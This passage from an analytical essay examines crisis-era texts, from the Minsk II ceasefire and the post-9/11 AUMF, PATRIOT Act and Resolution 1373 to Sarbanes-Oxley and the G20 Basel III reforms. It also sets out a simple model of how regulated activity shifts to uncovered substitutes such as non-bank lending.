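The Minsk II ceasefire of 12 February 2015 was even vaguer about the order of steps. The leaders of Ukraine, Russia, France and Germany negotiated through the night while Russian-backed separatists were attacking the Ukrainian-held town of Debaltseve. A ceasefire from September 2014 had already failed. The 13-point text called for a truce, the withdrawal of foreign forces, local elections and special status for the separatist areas, and the return of the border to Ukrainian control.

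The text said that Ukraine would start to regain the border the day after the elections, but not whether foreign forces had to leave before the vote, so both Ukraine and Russia could cite it to support their positions. Ukraine argued that it could not hold a free election in territory under armed occupation, so security had to come first. Russia, which denied being a party to the conflict, insisted on the elections and special status first.

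The separatists took Debaltseve within days of the ceasefire's start. The dispute over the order of steps lasted seven years. One formula meant to settle it would have put special status into effect provisionally on election day and permanently once observers had approved the vote. Ukraine accepted the formula in 2019 amid street protests, but the elections never took place. Since the dispute remained unsolved for so long, the all-night drafting session cannot be the main reason for the gap. In February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that the Minsk agreements no longer existed.

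## Powers drafted too broadly: emergency laws passed in days or weeks

The Korean and Minsk texts have gaps because enemies negotiated them. Legislators passing an emergency law are mostly on the same side, and their usual mistake is to make it too broad, so that it covers people, conduct or years that have little to do with the crisis. Less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress and the UN Security Council had adopted three texts with a reputation for being too broad. Congress passed a fourth the following summer, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

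| Text | Time taken | Votes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | 3 days from the attacks to passage | 98–0 and 420–1 | In force, no end date |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days from the attacks to signature, 3 of them for the final bill | 98–1 and 357–66 | Mostly in force; the section behind the phone-records programme expired in 2020 |
| Security Council Resolution 1373 | 17 days from the attacks | 15–0 | In force, no end date |
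| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 35 days from WorldCom's disclosure to signature | 99–0 and 423–3 | In force, with exemptions for smaller companies |

### How hurry widens a law

Officials who have to produce a bill in days draw on proposals they already have. Sir John Chilcot, a retired British civil servant, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee's inquiry into bills rushed through Parliament, *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), that the temptation to add one or two things "from the back pocket" to a fast-moving emergency measure is nearly irresistible. In 1998, after a bomb killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland, Parliament passed a terrorism act in two days. Tony Blair, the prime minister, told MPs that the government was also using the occasion to enact long-held plans on conspiracy to commit crimes abroad. The act's main provision let courts convict people of belonging to a banned group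 partly on a senior police officer's opinion. A decade later, the chief prosecutor for England and Wales knew of no case there that had used the act.

Britain's 2001 anti-terrorism act let the government freeze assets even when no terrorism was involved. In 2008 the government used this power against Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank.

The attribution test counts earlier drafts as preparation, but a draft kept in a ministry's files may have had no outside criticism. That criticism usually comes at committee hearings, where people can point out that a clause would affect them by accident. Governments in a hurry skip these hearings. In New Zealand, a government with a majority can move "urgency" and pass a bill without sending it to a committee. *‘Urgent’ Legislation in the New Zealand House of Representatives* (McLeay, Geiringer and Higbee, 2012) counts 88 occasions between 1987 and 2010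 when governments used urgency to avoid committee scrutiny.

Few legislators want to vote against an emergency law, because they may be blamed for the next attack if they do and rarely face consequences for supporting a power that turns out to be too wide. Lord Baker, the home secretary behind Britain's widely mocked Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, defended its speed to the Lords committee by asking what people would have said to him if he had waited and a dog had killed another child. Eric Metcalfe of the law reform group JUSTICE could not recall Parliament refusing a government's request to fast-track a bill in the previous 20 or 30 years.

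Drafters also have good reason to write broadly because they do not yet know who or what caused the crisis. Broad wording is sensible in the first week but becomes a flaw if nobody narrows it once the facts are known.

### The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force

The leaders of both parties in Congress negotiated the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) directly with the White House. Because they bypassed the committees, there is no committee report explaining what its words mean. The drafts appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007). On 12 September the White House asked for power to use force against those behind the attacks and also "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Key legislators refused to grant the second power, which had no limit of place, time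 or enemy.

The version that passed on 14 September has one operative sentence of 60 words. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. It names no enemy and has no end date. Earlier authorisations had allowed force against countries, but never against "organizations" or "persons".

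The timetable discouraged the House from amending the bill, because the Senate had agreed to hold no further votes until the middle of the following week and any change would have delayed the law until then. The House rejected a motion that would have required the president to report on his actions every 60 days. A few days' delay would have done little harm, since the invasion of Afghanistan did not begin until 7 October.

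Presidents have since used the law far beyond Afghanistan, in at least 22 countries by 2021, including Yemen, Libya and the Philippines, according to a Brown University count cited in *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026). The Bush administration cited it to justify electronic surveillance without court orders. Government lawyers read it to cover "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in the text, and in 2014 the Obama administration applied it to Islamic State, which had publicly broken with al-Qaeda. *Justice Breyer and the AUMF* (Vladeck, 2024) describes a "rather stunning drift" of war powers to presidents, in which Congress acquiesced.

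The Supreme Court set some limits. In 2004 it accepted that Congress had authorised the detention of Yaser Hamdi, an American captured in Afghanistan, but ruled that he must have a chance to challenge it before a neutral decision-maker. Two years later it held that the military commissions President Bush had set up to try detainees exceeded his authority.

In December 2025 Congress repealed its authorisations for the two Iraq wars, but a bill to repeal the 2001 law has not progressed. Commentators disagree about how much that law still matters. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, argues that successive administrations have stretched it past any reasonable interpretation to fight a war without foreseeable end. Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, thinks it matters much less than it did. The United States now detains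 few people under it, and some of the terrorist groups have declined. Presidents have also developed theories of their own constitutional power to use force, and President Trump has relied on that power, not the AUMF, for using force in Iran.

Haste is a poor explanation for most of what followed the AUMF, although Congress wrote it in three days with almost no preparation. The negotiators removed the widest clause within two days. Dixon's argument also implies that presidents went beyond the wording. The missing end date was normal, since the Iraq authorisations of 1991 and 2002 had none either. With a few more weeks, Congress might have added a duty to report and perhaps named an enemy. But it has had 25 years to do both, and in 2011 it passed a law endorsing the detention of members of "associated forces".

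### The USA PATRIOT Act

About a week after the September 11 attacks, the Justice Department sent Congress proposals for new police and surveillance powers, some of which Congress had rejected in the 1990s. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a version with tighter limits, but in October House leaders replaced it overnight with a text closer to the Senate's, and the House voted on the new text the same day. Sponsors introduced the final bill, the USA PATRIOT Act, on 23 October 2001, and President Bush signed it on 26 October.

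The USA Patriot Act's most notorious provision is section 215, which let the FBI ask a secret court to order any business to hand over "any tangible things" for a terrorism investigation. From May 2006 that court accepted the government's argument that the section allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of most phone calls made in the United States. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not their content. The public learned the details in June 2013, when the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection the following month. Section 215 expired in March 2020, after the two houses failed to agree on a renewal.

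Secrecy did more damage than hurried drafting in the case of the phone-records programme, because for seven years hardly anyone outside the government could contest the court's reading of the law. The government's legal case depended on the word "relevant", arguing that a whole database is relevant if investigators may need to search any part of it. That word was not in the section in 2001. Congress added it as a restriction in March 2006, after more than a year of debate. By then the NSA had been collecting the records since October 2001 on the president's order alone.

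Section 213 is a better example of an overly broad power that came from a proposal written before the crisis. It lets investigators search a home or office and tell the owner later, and it applies to any federal crime. Of more than 11,000 requests that federal courts reported for 2013, about 50 concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. Congress reviewed the section in 2006, set a time limit for telling the owner and required annual reports, but did not confine it to terrorism. With more months in 2001, Congress would therefore probably have added those two safeguards and left the scope unchanged.

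### Security Council Resolution 1373

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, in a meeting that lasted a few minutes. It obliges every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, refuse them safe haven and punish terrorist acts as serious offences. The Council had until then mostly imposed duties to deal with a particular country or conflict, but this resolution had no limit of place or time. In 2002 the international lawyer Paul Szasz wrote that the Council had started to legislate. Within two years every member state had reported to the Council's new counter-terrorism committee on the steps it was taking.

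The resolution does not define terrorism, so each government applies these duties to whatever its own law defines as terrorism. UN human rights experts have complained that some governments adopted definitions broad enough to cover peaceful opponents.

The drafters took several of the resolution's financial obligations from a 1999 UN convention on terrorist financing. That convention covers acts meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government, but the drafters left this definition out. UN members were already arguing over a general convention on terrorism, which they have still not finished. They disagreed about whether it should cover national liberation movements and the conduct of regular armies. If the drafters had insisted on a definition in September 2001, the Council would probably not have voted unanimously.

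The resolution's brief treatment of human rights looks more like a product of haste. It mentions them only once, in a clause on granting refugee status. In January 2003 the Council added that all measures against terrorism must comply with human rights law, and no member opposed it. The resolution never expires, and narrowing or ending it would be harder because that would take a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto.

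### Sarbanes-Oxley and the argument over crisis law

Enron collapsed in December 2001, and WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that it had misstated billions of dollars of costs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, signed on 30 July, applied to nearly every company listed in the United States. It created a board to oversee auditors, barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and required audit committees to consist of independent directors. It also banned most company loans to executives and made chief executives certify the accounts. Section 404 requires companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment.

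Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, compared four of these rules with the research available when Congress voted, in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). The rules covered consulting by auditors, independent audit committees, executive loans and certification. She concluded that most of the evidence gave little reason to expect any of them to work. In her account, advocates had these proposals ready before the scandals, and legislators facing a falling stock market and an election adopted them without looking at the research. She wanted the rules to become optional. Her later article *Regulating in the Dark* proposed that financial laws passed in a crisis should expire after a fixed number of years unless Congress re-enacts them.

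John Coffee of Columbia University opposes automatic expiry in his reply, *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), which is mainly about the bank law that followed the 2008 crash. He argues that investors rarely organise because they are numerous and each has little at stake, while companies lobby all the time. Only a crisis makes voters angry enough to overcome this. Once the anger fades, industry wins exemptions, delays and smaller budgets for regulators, and Coffee compares the rise and fall of regulation to a sine curve. Automatic expiry would make things worse, because opponents of a law would only have to block its renewal instead of winning a vote to repeal it.

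They differ mainly over what legislators do in calm times. Romano's proposal makes sense if legislators then weigh evidence more carefully, and Coffee's objection holds if they then listen mostly to lobbyists. What later happened to section 404 fits both accounts. Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's check in 2010, and exempted newly listed companies for up to five years in 2012. Small companies had a strong case, since the costs fell hardest on them, and they also had effective lobbyists.

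*SOX after Ten Years* (2014), by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It found that the Act's direct costs were substantial and weighed most on smaller companies, but fell over time as regulators changed how they applied it. Surveys of people close to financial reporting suggested real benefits, and the quality of accounts seemed to have improved, though the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak. The review found no clear evidence that the Act had discouraged risk-taking or driven away share listings, and called its net effect on society inconclusive. It also noted that the Act had survived almost intact despite severe criticism, which fits Romano's warning that crisis laws are hard to undo and counts against the idea that industry always weakens them.

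Regulators contributed more than Congress to the cost of section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission expected compliance to cost each company about $91,000 a year, but an early survey of larger companies put the first-year average above $4 million. The section is two short paragraphs long, and much of the expense came from the detailed auditing standard that the new oversight board wrote over the following two years. The board replaced that standard with a less demanding one in 2007.

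The Act was also less hasty than its reputation suggests. The House had passed its own bill in April 2002, and the Senate Banking Committee had held ten hearings. But some clauses missed this scrutiny. In July Senator Trent Lott used a Senate floor amendment to add a crime of obstructing an official proceeding. Prosecutors later used it against hundreds of people who had entered the Capitol on 6 January 2021, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that it covers only interference with records and other evidence. Careful scrutiny did not reliably keep clauses from being too broad, either. Another clause, on destroying evidence, had gone through committee, and prosecutors used it against a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard, before the Court narrowed it in 2015.

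### Do fast laws turn out worse?

Witnesses told the Lords committee that rushed laws are bad laws, but offered little evidence. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called such laws "invariably bad". Asked for examples that had proved redundant or unworkable, its witness could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act. That Act went through the Commons in a single sitting planned to end at 4 a.m., but it had a normal passage through the Lords. Lord Baker blames its problems on later amendments that let owners argue endlessly in court about what counts as a pit bull. The committee listed more than 30 fast-tracked bills from the previous two decades, which one witness put at under 5% of the total. It did not compare them with slower laws, and one professor it heard from accepted that the effect of scrutiny on quality is hard to prove.

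McLeay and her colleagues identified 830 New Zealand bills that received urgency at some stage and interviewed 19 people, mostly participants in the process. Interviewees named several rushed laws with mistakes, and observers said that governments often had to amend such laws later. Still, the researchers could not tell whether urgency usually harms the quality of laws.

Laer (2017), in *Patterns of Lawmaking*, studied 11,584 laws that Congress passed over more than four decades and found that laws pass faster and are longer in crises. This is what one would expect if officials were using crises to pass proposals they had already prepared. Longer laws also attract more amendments, both in Hungary and in a wider group of European countries.

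The time a bill spends in parliament predicts much less about whether the law will later be amended. Among about 2,200 laws passed in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012, those that had spent longer in parliament were, if anything, slightly more likely to need amending. Among Hungarian laws amended within the same parliamentary term, the time a bill took to pass made no significant difference to the number of changes. Some bills may take longer because they are controversial, and controversial laws are more likely to change when power changes hands. *EU law revisions and legislative drift* (2014) found that major revisions of 158 important European acts were more likely when decision-makers' preferences had shifted.

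Preparation seems to matter more. In the four-country data, laws were about a third less likely to be amended at any given time if the government had published an assessment of their likely effects. Governments choose which bills to assess, so the assessments may not be the cause. Amendments are also a poor measure of quality. The 2001 AUMF would count as perfectly stable because its wording hasn't changed in 25 years.

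The evidence from courts is limited to individual cases. Britain's terrorism act of 1974, passed within days of the Birmingham pub bombings, allowed police to hold suspects for seven days, a power the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against. In 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that detaining foreign suspects without trial under the 2001 act was incompatible with human rights law. Parliament took 17 days to pass a replacement, partly because the old powers were about to expire. Terrorism laws attract legal challenges however long they take to pass, so these cases do not show how much haste contributed to the rulings.

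The UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010) records that the Lords committee persuaded the British government to justify each request to fast-track a bill. Some hurried bills also allow time for outside advice. In 2008 the government took about six weeks to respond to a ruling that had restricted the use of anonymous witnesses in criminal trials. It consulted the Law Society, which thought its advice had improved the text and called the process a model for fast-tracking, but JUSTICE called the same act poorly drafted.

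## Summit promises and national delivery: the G20 financial reforms after 2008

Congress and the Security Council made binding law within days or weeks of a shock. After the crash of 2008, governments agreed on their aims almost as quickly but gave themselves years to turn them into law. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Over the next year and ten days, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Washington, London and Pittsburgh and promised a long list of financial reforms, without writing a treaty. Most of the list is now law in most of the G20. The main item was a set of bank rules called Basel III. The last part of these rules was due almost four years ago, and the United States has still not adopted it.

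### Leaders, standard-setters and national law

The leaders agreed on the aims and left the content to standard-setting bodies, where central bankers and regulators write common rules. Each country then had to put the rules into its own law. At the London summit in April 2009, the leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to coordinate the work and report on which countries had carried out the reforms, but its decisions are not legally binding.

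Bank capital is the money shareholders have put into a bank, plus the profits they have left in it, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Under central clearing, a clearing house stands between the two sides of a derivative, takes collateral from both and pays if one of them defaults. Resolution is a legal procedure for restructuring or closing a failing bank without an ordinary bankruptcy or a taxpayer rescue, often through a "bail-in", which cancels some of the bank's debts or turns them into shares.

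Some promises were more precise than others. At Pittsburgh the leaders agreed that standardised derivatives contracts would go through clearing houses by the end of 2012 at the latest, but they only asked the FSB to develop tools for resolving failing financial firms.

### Basel III from summit to statute

At Pittsburgh, the G20 leaders pledged in a couple of sentences to develop international rules by the end of 2010 that would improve the amount and quality of bank capital. They aimed to have the rules in use by the end of 2012. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that had already written two sets of bank rules, met the first deadline.

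The rules compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones, so a $100 loan with a weight of 50% counts as $50. Under the earlier rules, a bank needed common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, equal to 2% of this total. Basel III raised the minimum to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%, which a bank can run down in bad times if it limits its dividends. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs $70 billion of common equity to meet the minimum and the buffer, up from $20 billion under the earlier rules. A second standard, also from 2010, required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals.

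These texts left open who calculates the risk weights. Large banks used their own models, and two banks could give similar loans very different weights. The committee took until December 2017 to agree on an "output floor", under which a bank's own models cannot bring its risk-weighted total below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. Several European governments had resisted a high floor because their banks held many mortgages that the models rated as very safe.

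According to a law-firm note on JD Supra, the committee first set January 2022 as the start date for the 2017 package, then moved it to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The floor was to be phased in over five years.

The EU and the United States had both written the main 2010 capital rules into law by the end of 2013, about a year late. The 2017 package has gone much more slowly:

- **European Union.** It applied most of the package from January 2025. Later that year it put off the rules on banks' trading for a second time, to January 2027.
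- **United Kingdom.** The package starts on 1 January 2027, a year later than planned. British regulators said they wanted more clarity about American plans.
- **United States.** Regulators proposed rules in 2023 that, by their own estimate, would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned against them and the proposal failed.

American regulators tried again in 2026. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) points out that the new text has no deadline, which makes it hard for risk managers to get the money and staff to start preparing. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was getting ready to finalise its rules, citing testimony by Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision.

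### How much governments delivered

In 2025 the G20 asked the FSB to review how countries had carried out the reforms over 15 years, with Randal Quarles, a former head of the FSB, as outside chair. His interim report for the FSB, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), relies on monitoring that the FSB and the standard-setters had already published. The table combines its findings with those of later reports on the 2017 package.

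| Reform | Agreed | Originally due | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Basel III rules | 2010 | In stages, 2013 to 2019 | Widely adopted, often well after the deadline |
| Final Basel III rules | 2017 | January 2022 | In force or coming shortly in about 75% of jurisdictions in March 2026 |
| Loss-absorbing capacity for the largest banks | 2015 | 2019 and 2022 | Rules in every main home or host country except Brazil |
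| Resolution regimes | 2011 | No single date | Mostly in place for banks; weak on funding and cross-border bail-in |
| Derivatives reporting and clearing | 2009 | End of 2012 for clearing | In force where nearly all trading takes place |
| Bankers' pay | 2009 | No single date | Banks ahead of insurers and asset managers |

The 75% figure comes from the central bank governors who oversee the Basel Committee (MLex, *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation*, 2026), and is up from about 70% in May 2025. Both figures overstate adoption, because they count Argentina and the United States equally and include countries that have only promised to act soon. The FSB also measured adoption by the size of each country's banks and judged some of the gaps material.

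Derivatives reform missed its deadline but came close to its aim. The United States began to require clearing in 2013 and the EU in 2016. Clearing houses handled roughly a quarter of outstanding interest-rate derivatives in 2008 and now handle well over half. But in the latest five years that the FSB covers, no further member adopted comprehensive reporting rules, and the number with a framework for clearing rose by at most one. The countries without these rules account for little trading. A bigger weakness is that legal barriers still keep regulators from sharing the reports with each other. Reporting was meant to let regulators see dangerous positions building up, and many of those positions cross borders.

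The standard for loss-absorbing capacity was the best implemented of the reforms. This capacity consists of capital plus debt that the authorities can cancel or convert to equity if a bank fails. The 2015 standard set it at 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022 for the 29 or 30 banks that the FSB lists each year as important to the global financial system. The FSB estimated that every bank subject to the full requirement in 2022 met it. That group excluded the big Chinese banks, which had until 2025 to reach 16% and 2028 to reach 18%.

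Governments also dropped some plans. The FSB stopped listing globally important insurers in 2020, and a 2015 proposal to identify other large non-bank firms was never adopted, although lending outside banks was growing.

The evidence for some of these results is thin. A formal method for assessing banks' home regimes against the FSB's twelve resolution standards has existed since 2016, but nobody has used it for a full assessment. The yearly monitoring covers only some of the twelve and relies on governments' reports about themselves. By 2022 every member had reported a complete framework for watching risks across the financial system, but Quarles's team did not check this.

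### March 2020 and March 2023

Banks have much more capital than they had in 2008. Common equity at the largest American banks rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12% by 2016. Basel III contributed to this rise, but so did the Federal Reserve's yearly stress tests, which forced banks to build capital, and investors' wariness of thinly capitalised banks.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to turn assets into cash. None of the largest banks failed. The worst strain was in money market funds and bond markets, and central banks had to step in to keep them working. The outcome was favourable for the banks, but it is hard to tell how much was due to their own strength, because governments were guaranteeing loans and supporting household incomes on an enormous scale.

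The reforms faced a harsher test in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank in California failed. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the US government guaranteed all the bank's deposits. The Basel liquidity rule did not apply to the bank, because Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and 2019. Full adoption of Basel III might not have saved it, because the agreement sets no minimum capital for losses from rising interest rates on ordinary long-term holdings. The Basel Committee had considered setting one but left the matter to national supervisors.

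Credit Suisse, which was on the FSB's list, failed nine days later. It had reported common equity of about 14% at the end of 2022, well above the minimum, but meeting the capital rules did not prevent a collapse in confidence. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan but did not use it. They arranged a takeover by UBS with emergency loans and a state guarantee, and wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds.

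The FSB judged that its standards offered a credible framework, and that loss-absorbing capacity, planning and cooperation between authorities had softened Credit Suisse's failure. It also holds that the Basel reforms helped prevent a worse banking crisis in 2023. Most of the credit for that belongs to the 2010 rules, since the EU, the United States, Britain and Switzerland had not started applying the 2017 package. In 2021, the FSB's evaluation of its reforms for very large banks found those banks more resilient and easier to resolve, with net benefits to society. The FSB was assessing its own work both times, and the Swiss decision to avoid resolution casts some doubt on the finding that banks had become easier to resolve.

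Quarles's foreword proposes a tougher measure, how often public authorities have to make extraordinary interventions. They did so twice in three years. The 2023 rescues were far smaller than those of 2008, though, and the largest banks mostly took in deposits that customers had pulled from weaker ones.

Governments have been slow to close a known gap in how they fund failing banks. A bank in resolution may need large, short-term loans from the state until markets trust it again. Reviews of national financial systems had found weak arrangements for such loans in several FSB members as early as 2018, but the FSB did not monitor these arrangements comprehensively. Switzerland had no such scheme in law in March 2023 and created one by emergency decree. According to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, a peer review it published in 2026 found that governments have more work to do to keep resolution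 a credible option for large banks. Wood (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview with the FSB's John Schindler, names China and the EU among those with a failing grade.

### Why pledges without legal force lasted

The Agreed Framework with North Korea was also a political commitment, but it lasted only eight years. The G20 pledges have lasted 17, partly because the parties' incentives were different. North Korea froze its reactors in exchange for benefits it expected from Washington, so late American deliveries gave it a reason to stop complying. A government that makes its own banks safer gains from that whether or not other governments do the same. It is mostly reluctant to move first, because its banks may lose business to foreign rivals with lighter rules.

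Countries also quickly turned the pledges into law. No parliament had to ratify the Pittsburgh statement, which avoided the wait that now faces the Pandemic Agreement. Once a country had passed its own statute, its banks had to obey it, and a later government would have to change the law to reverse course. The largest banks then spent heavily on compliance, which gave them less reason to want all of the reforms repealed.

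Monitoring kept the reforms on the agenda after the leaders had turned to other matters. Peer review is a condition of FSB membership, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, and G20 communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024. The Basel Committee's reviews put more pressure on governments than the FSB's because its assessors compare a country's rules with the standard line by line and publish a grade. Several countries amended their rules during the assessment. But when the committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant" in 2014, the EU kept most of the rules in question. Publishing grades is effective when a government cares about its grade and has no strong domestic reason to accept a bad one.

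These results match the finding, from the review of 224 treaty studies, that trade and finance agreements tend to work. They may also be due partly to promises that were easy to keep, since many governments would have raised capital requirements after 2008 without any summit.

### Why the last steps are slipping

The FSB found that governments have carried out the recommendations from just after the crisis most fully and the more recent ones less evenly. It suggests that governments acted on the early recommendations because the crisis was still recent, and adds that the pandemic may have distracted regulators. It calls the recent slowdown worrisome.

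Fading memory of the crisis is a plausible cause of the slowdown, but later recommendations have also had less time and deal with harder subjects. The pandemic cannot fully explain the slowdown, which began earlier, about ten years after Lehman collapsed. *Financial Stability Board Publishes Progress Report*, a 2019 summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reported that progress on derivatives had lagged since 2018, while the core Basel rules had generally arrived on time. This timing fits the cycle John Coffee described, in which industry regains its influence once voters stop being angry, but it would also fit if the easier reforms had been done first.

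The 2017 package is expensive for particular banks, and its benefit is harder to explain to voters than that of the first rules. Opponents can also argue, with some force, that banks have already doubled their capital and need less of an increase than they did in 2010. The argument is weaker against the output floor, because a capital ratio means little if a bank can use its own model to shrink the total its capital is measured against.

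Countries prolong the delay by waiting for one another. In the early years, a country without the new rules stood out. Now the United States is the one without them, and Britain has cited American uncertainty as its reason to wait. Other governments give similar reasons for putting off minimum collateral rules on loans of securities. The wish for a level playing field can speed up reform or slow it down, depending largely on what the biggest market does.

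The FSB cannot force governments to carry out its recommendations. Its second report on delivery, in 2026, examines whether it could write them in a way that makes governments more likely to do so. The FSB also describes progress on resolution as "evident but uneven", according to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*. Switzerland proposed far-reaching changes to its regime after the Credit Suisse crisis, and Quarles's team regretted that a country should need a major crisis to act.

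### Was haste to blame?

The leaders made their summit promises quickly, but regulators had already done preparatory work. The Basel Committee had been writing bank rules since the 1980s, clearing houses already handled many interest-rate swaps, and the FSB's predecessor had published recommendations in April 2008, five months before Lehman failed. The leaders also avoided the usual danger of hurried drafting by leaving the detailed rules to specialists, who published the first Basel III texts in December 2010, about 15 months after the Pittsburgh summit.

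The reforms' main flaw is that countries delivered them late and unevenly, mostly because of disagreement and cost. The European governments that opposed a high output floor in 2017 had the same banks with the same mortgages in 2010, so the committee probably could not have agreed on a floor then either. Insisting on one could have delayed the capital increase that produced most of the benefit.

The trading rules are where lack of time mattered. In July 2009 the Basel Committee patched its rules on banks' trading losses, which had proved far too lenient, and promised a fundamental review. The review produced a standard in 2016, which the committee had to revise in 2019. By then reform had become harder to pass, and the EU postponed these rules twice. With another year, the committee might have written something better than a patch, but banks would have stayed under the old rules while the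 crisis continued.

Basel II, the previous set of rules, is the fairest comparison. The committee began work on it in the late 1990s, without the pressure of a crash, and published it in 2004. Basel II left the 2% minimum for common equity unchanged and let large banks use their own models to measure risk. American regulators issued their version only in December 2007, and no American bank had fully switched to it when Lehman failed.

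## How activity moves to what a rule leaves out

Basel III raised the cost of bank lending by requiring banks to back their loans with more capital. A company that finds bank loans too expensive can borrow instead from an investment fund, which the Basel rules do not cover. Most restrictions cause some displacement like this, including those that governments take years to write. Whether displacement defeats the restriction depends on how much activity moves and how much harm it does in its new place.

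### A small model

Suppose a rule bans A units of a harmful activity. A share s of those units moves to something the rule does not cover, where each unit does h times as much harm as before. The ban removes A units of harm and the substitute adds back A·s·h, so the net reduction in harm is A(1 − s·h).

If A = 100 and s = 0.6, 60 units move to the substitute. If the substitute is half as harmful as the original (h = 0.5), those 60 units do as much harm as 30 original units, and the net gain is 70. If it is twice as harmful (h = 2), they do as much harm as 120 original units, and the ban increases total harm by 20.

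| Share that moves | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 70 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 10 | −80 |

A ban leaves total harm unchanged when h = 1/s, where s is the share of the activity that moves to a substitute and h is how harmful the substitute is relative to the original. If 60% of the activity moves, the ban increases total harm only if the substitute is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as the original. When activity moves to several substitutes, total harm is unchanged when the products s·h for each substitute add up to 1.

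More activity moves when a close substitute exists, when people have a lot to gain from carrying on, and when capable governments or companies remain outside the rule. The value of h depends on what the substitute does, how easily others can monitor it, and which harm is counted. An underground nuclear test has an h near zero for fallout and near one for weapons development. North Korea's uranium enrichment was a more dangerous route to a bomb than its frozen reactors because it was much harder to find.

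Nobody directly observes how much activity moves to what a rule leaves out. The uncovered activity might have grown even without the rule, so its growth after a ban gives at most a rough upper limit on how much moved.

### Lending outside banks

Non-bank finance covers insurers, pension funds, investment funds, hedge funds and finance companies. The Financial Stability Board's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) puts its share of global financial assets at 51.0% at the end of 2024, or $256.8 trillion, compared with 38.0% for banks. Earlier editions put the non-bank share at about 42% in 2008, but the data have been revised, so figures from different editions do not match exactly.

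Much of that rise has little to do with bank rules. When share prices go up, a pension fund's assets grow without any loan leaving a bank. Rising prices accounted for over 85% of the growth in equity funds in 2024. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the rise simply to regulation. Between 2018 and 2023, as more of the Basel package took effect, banks grew slightly faster than non-banks (6.3% a year against 5.9%), and the 2024 share is close to its level before the pandemic.

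Studies of particular markets are better at separating regulation from other causes. In 2018 the economists Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru published one on American mortgages, where the share of new loans made by non-banks nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They found that banks pulled back more in places where local banks faced tighter constraints, and that non-banks filled part of the gap. This implies that s, the share of the banks' lost lending that reappeared elsewhere, was below one. The economists' model attributes roughly 60% of the non-banks' growth to regulation and 30% to better technology. The 60% is a share of the non-banks' growth, so it is not an estimate of s.

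In 2021, Rustom Irani and colleagues found a similar pattern in American corporate lending. Banks short of capital kept fewer of the loans they arranged, and non-banks took on more of them, especially those for which the new rules required more capital.

Whether the substitute is safer depends on the lender. Many private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, lock investors in for years and borrow little. They cannot suffer a run as a bank can, so their h for a banking panic is probably below one. But their borrowers may be deep in debt, and the funds' valuations can be out of date. Bond funds that let investors withdraw quickly but hold assets that are slow to sell are closer to banks in their exposure to runs. The Financial Stability Board counts $76.3 trillion, 15.4% of global financial assets, in a narrower group whose lending may carry bank-like risks.

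Banks also lend to non-banks, so some of the risk returns to the banks indirectly. Regulators have trouble tracking this risk. When the Board asked its members for data on private credit, they could identify about $0.5 trillion, while commercial estimates range from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

### Warheads and cruisers

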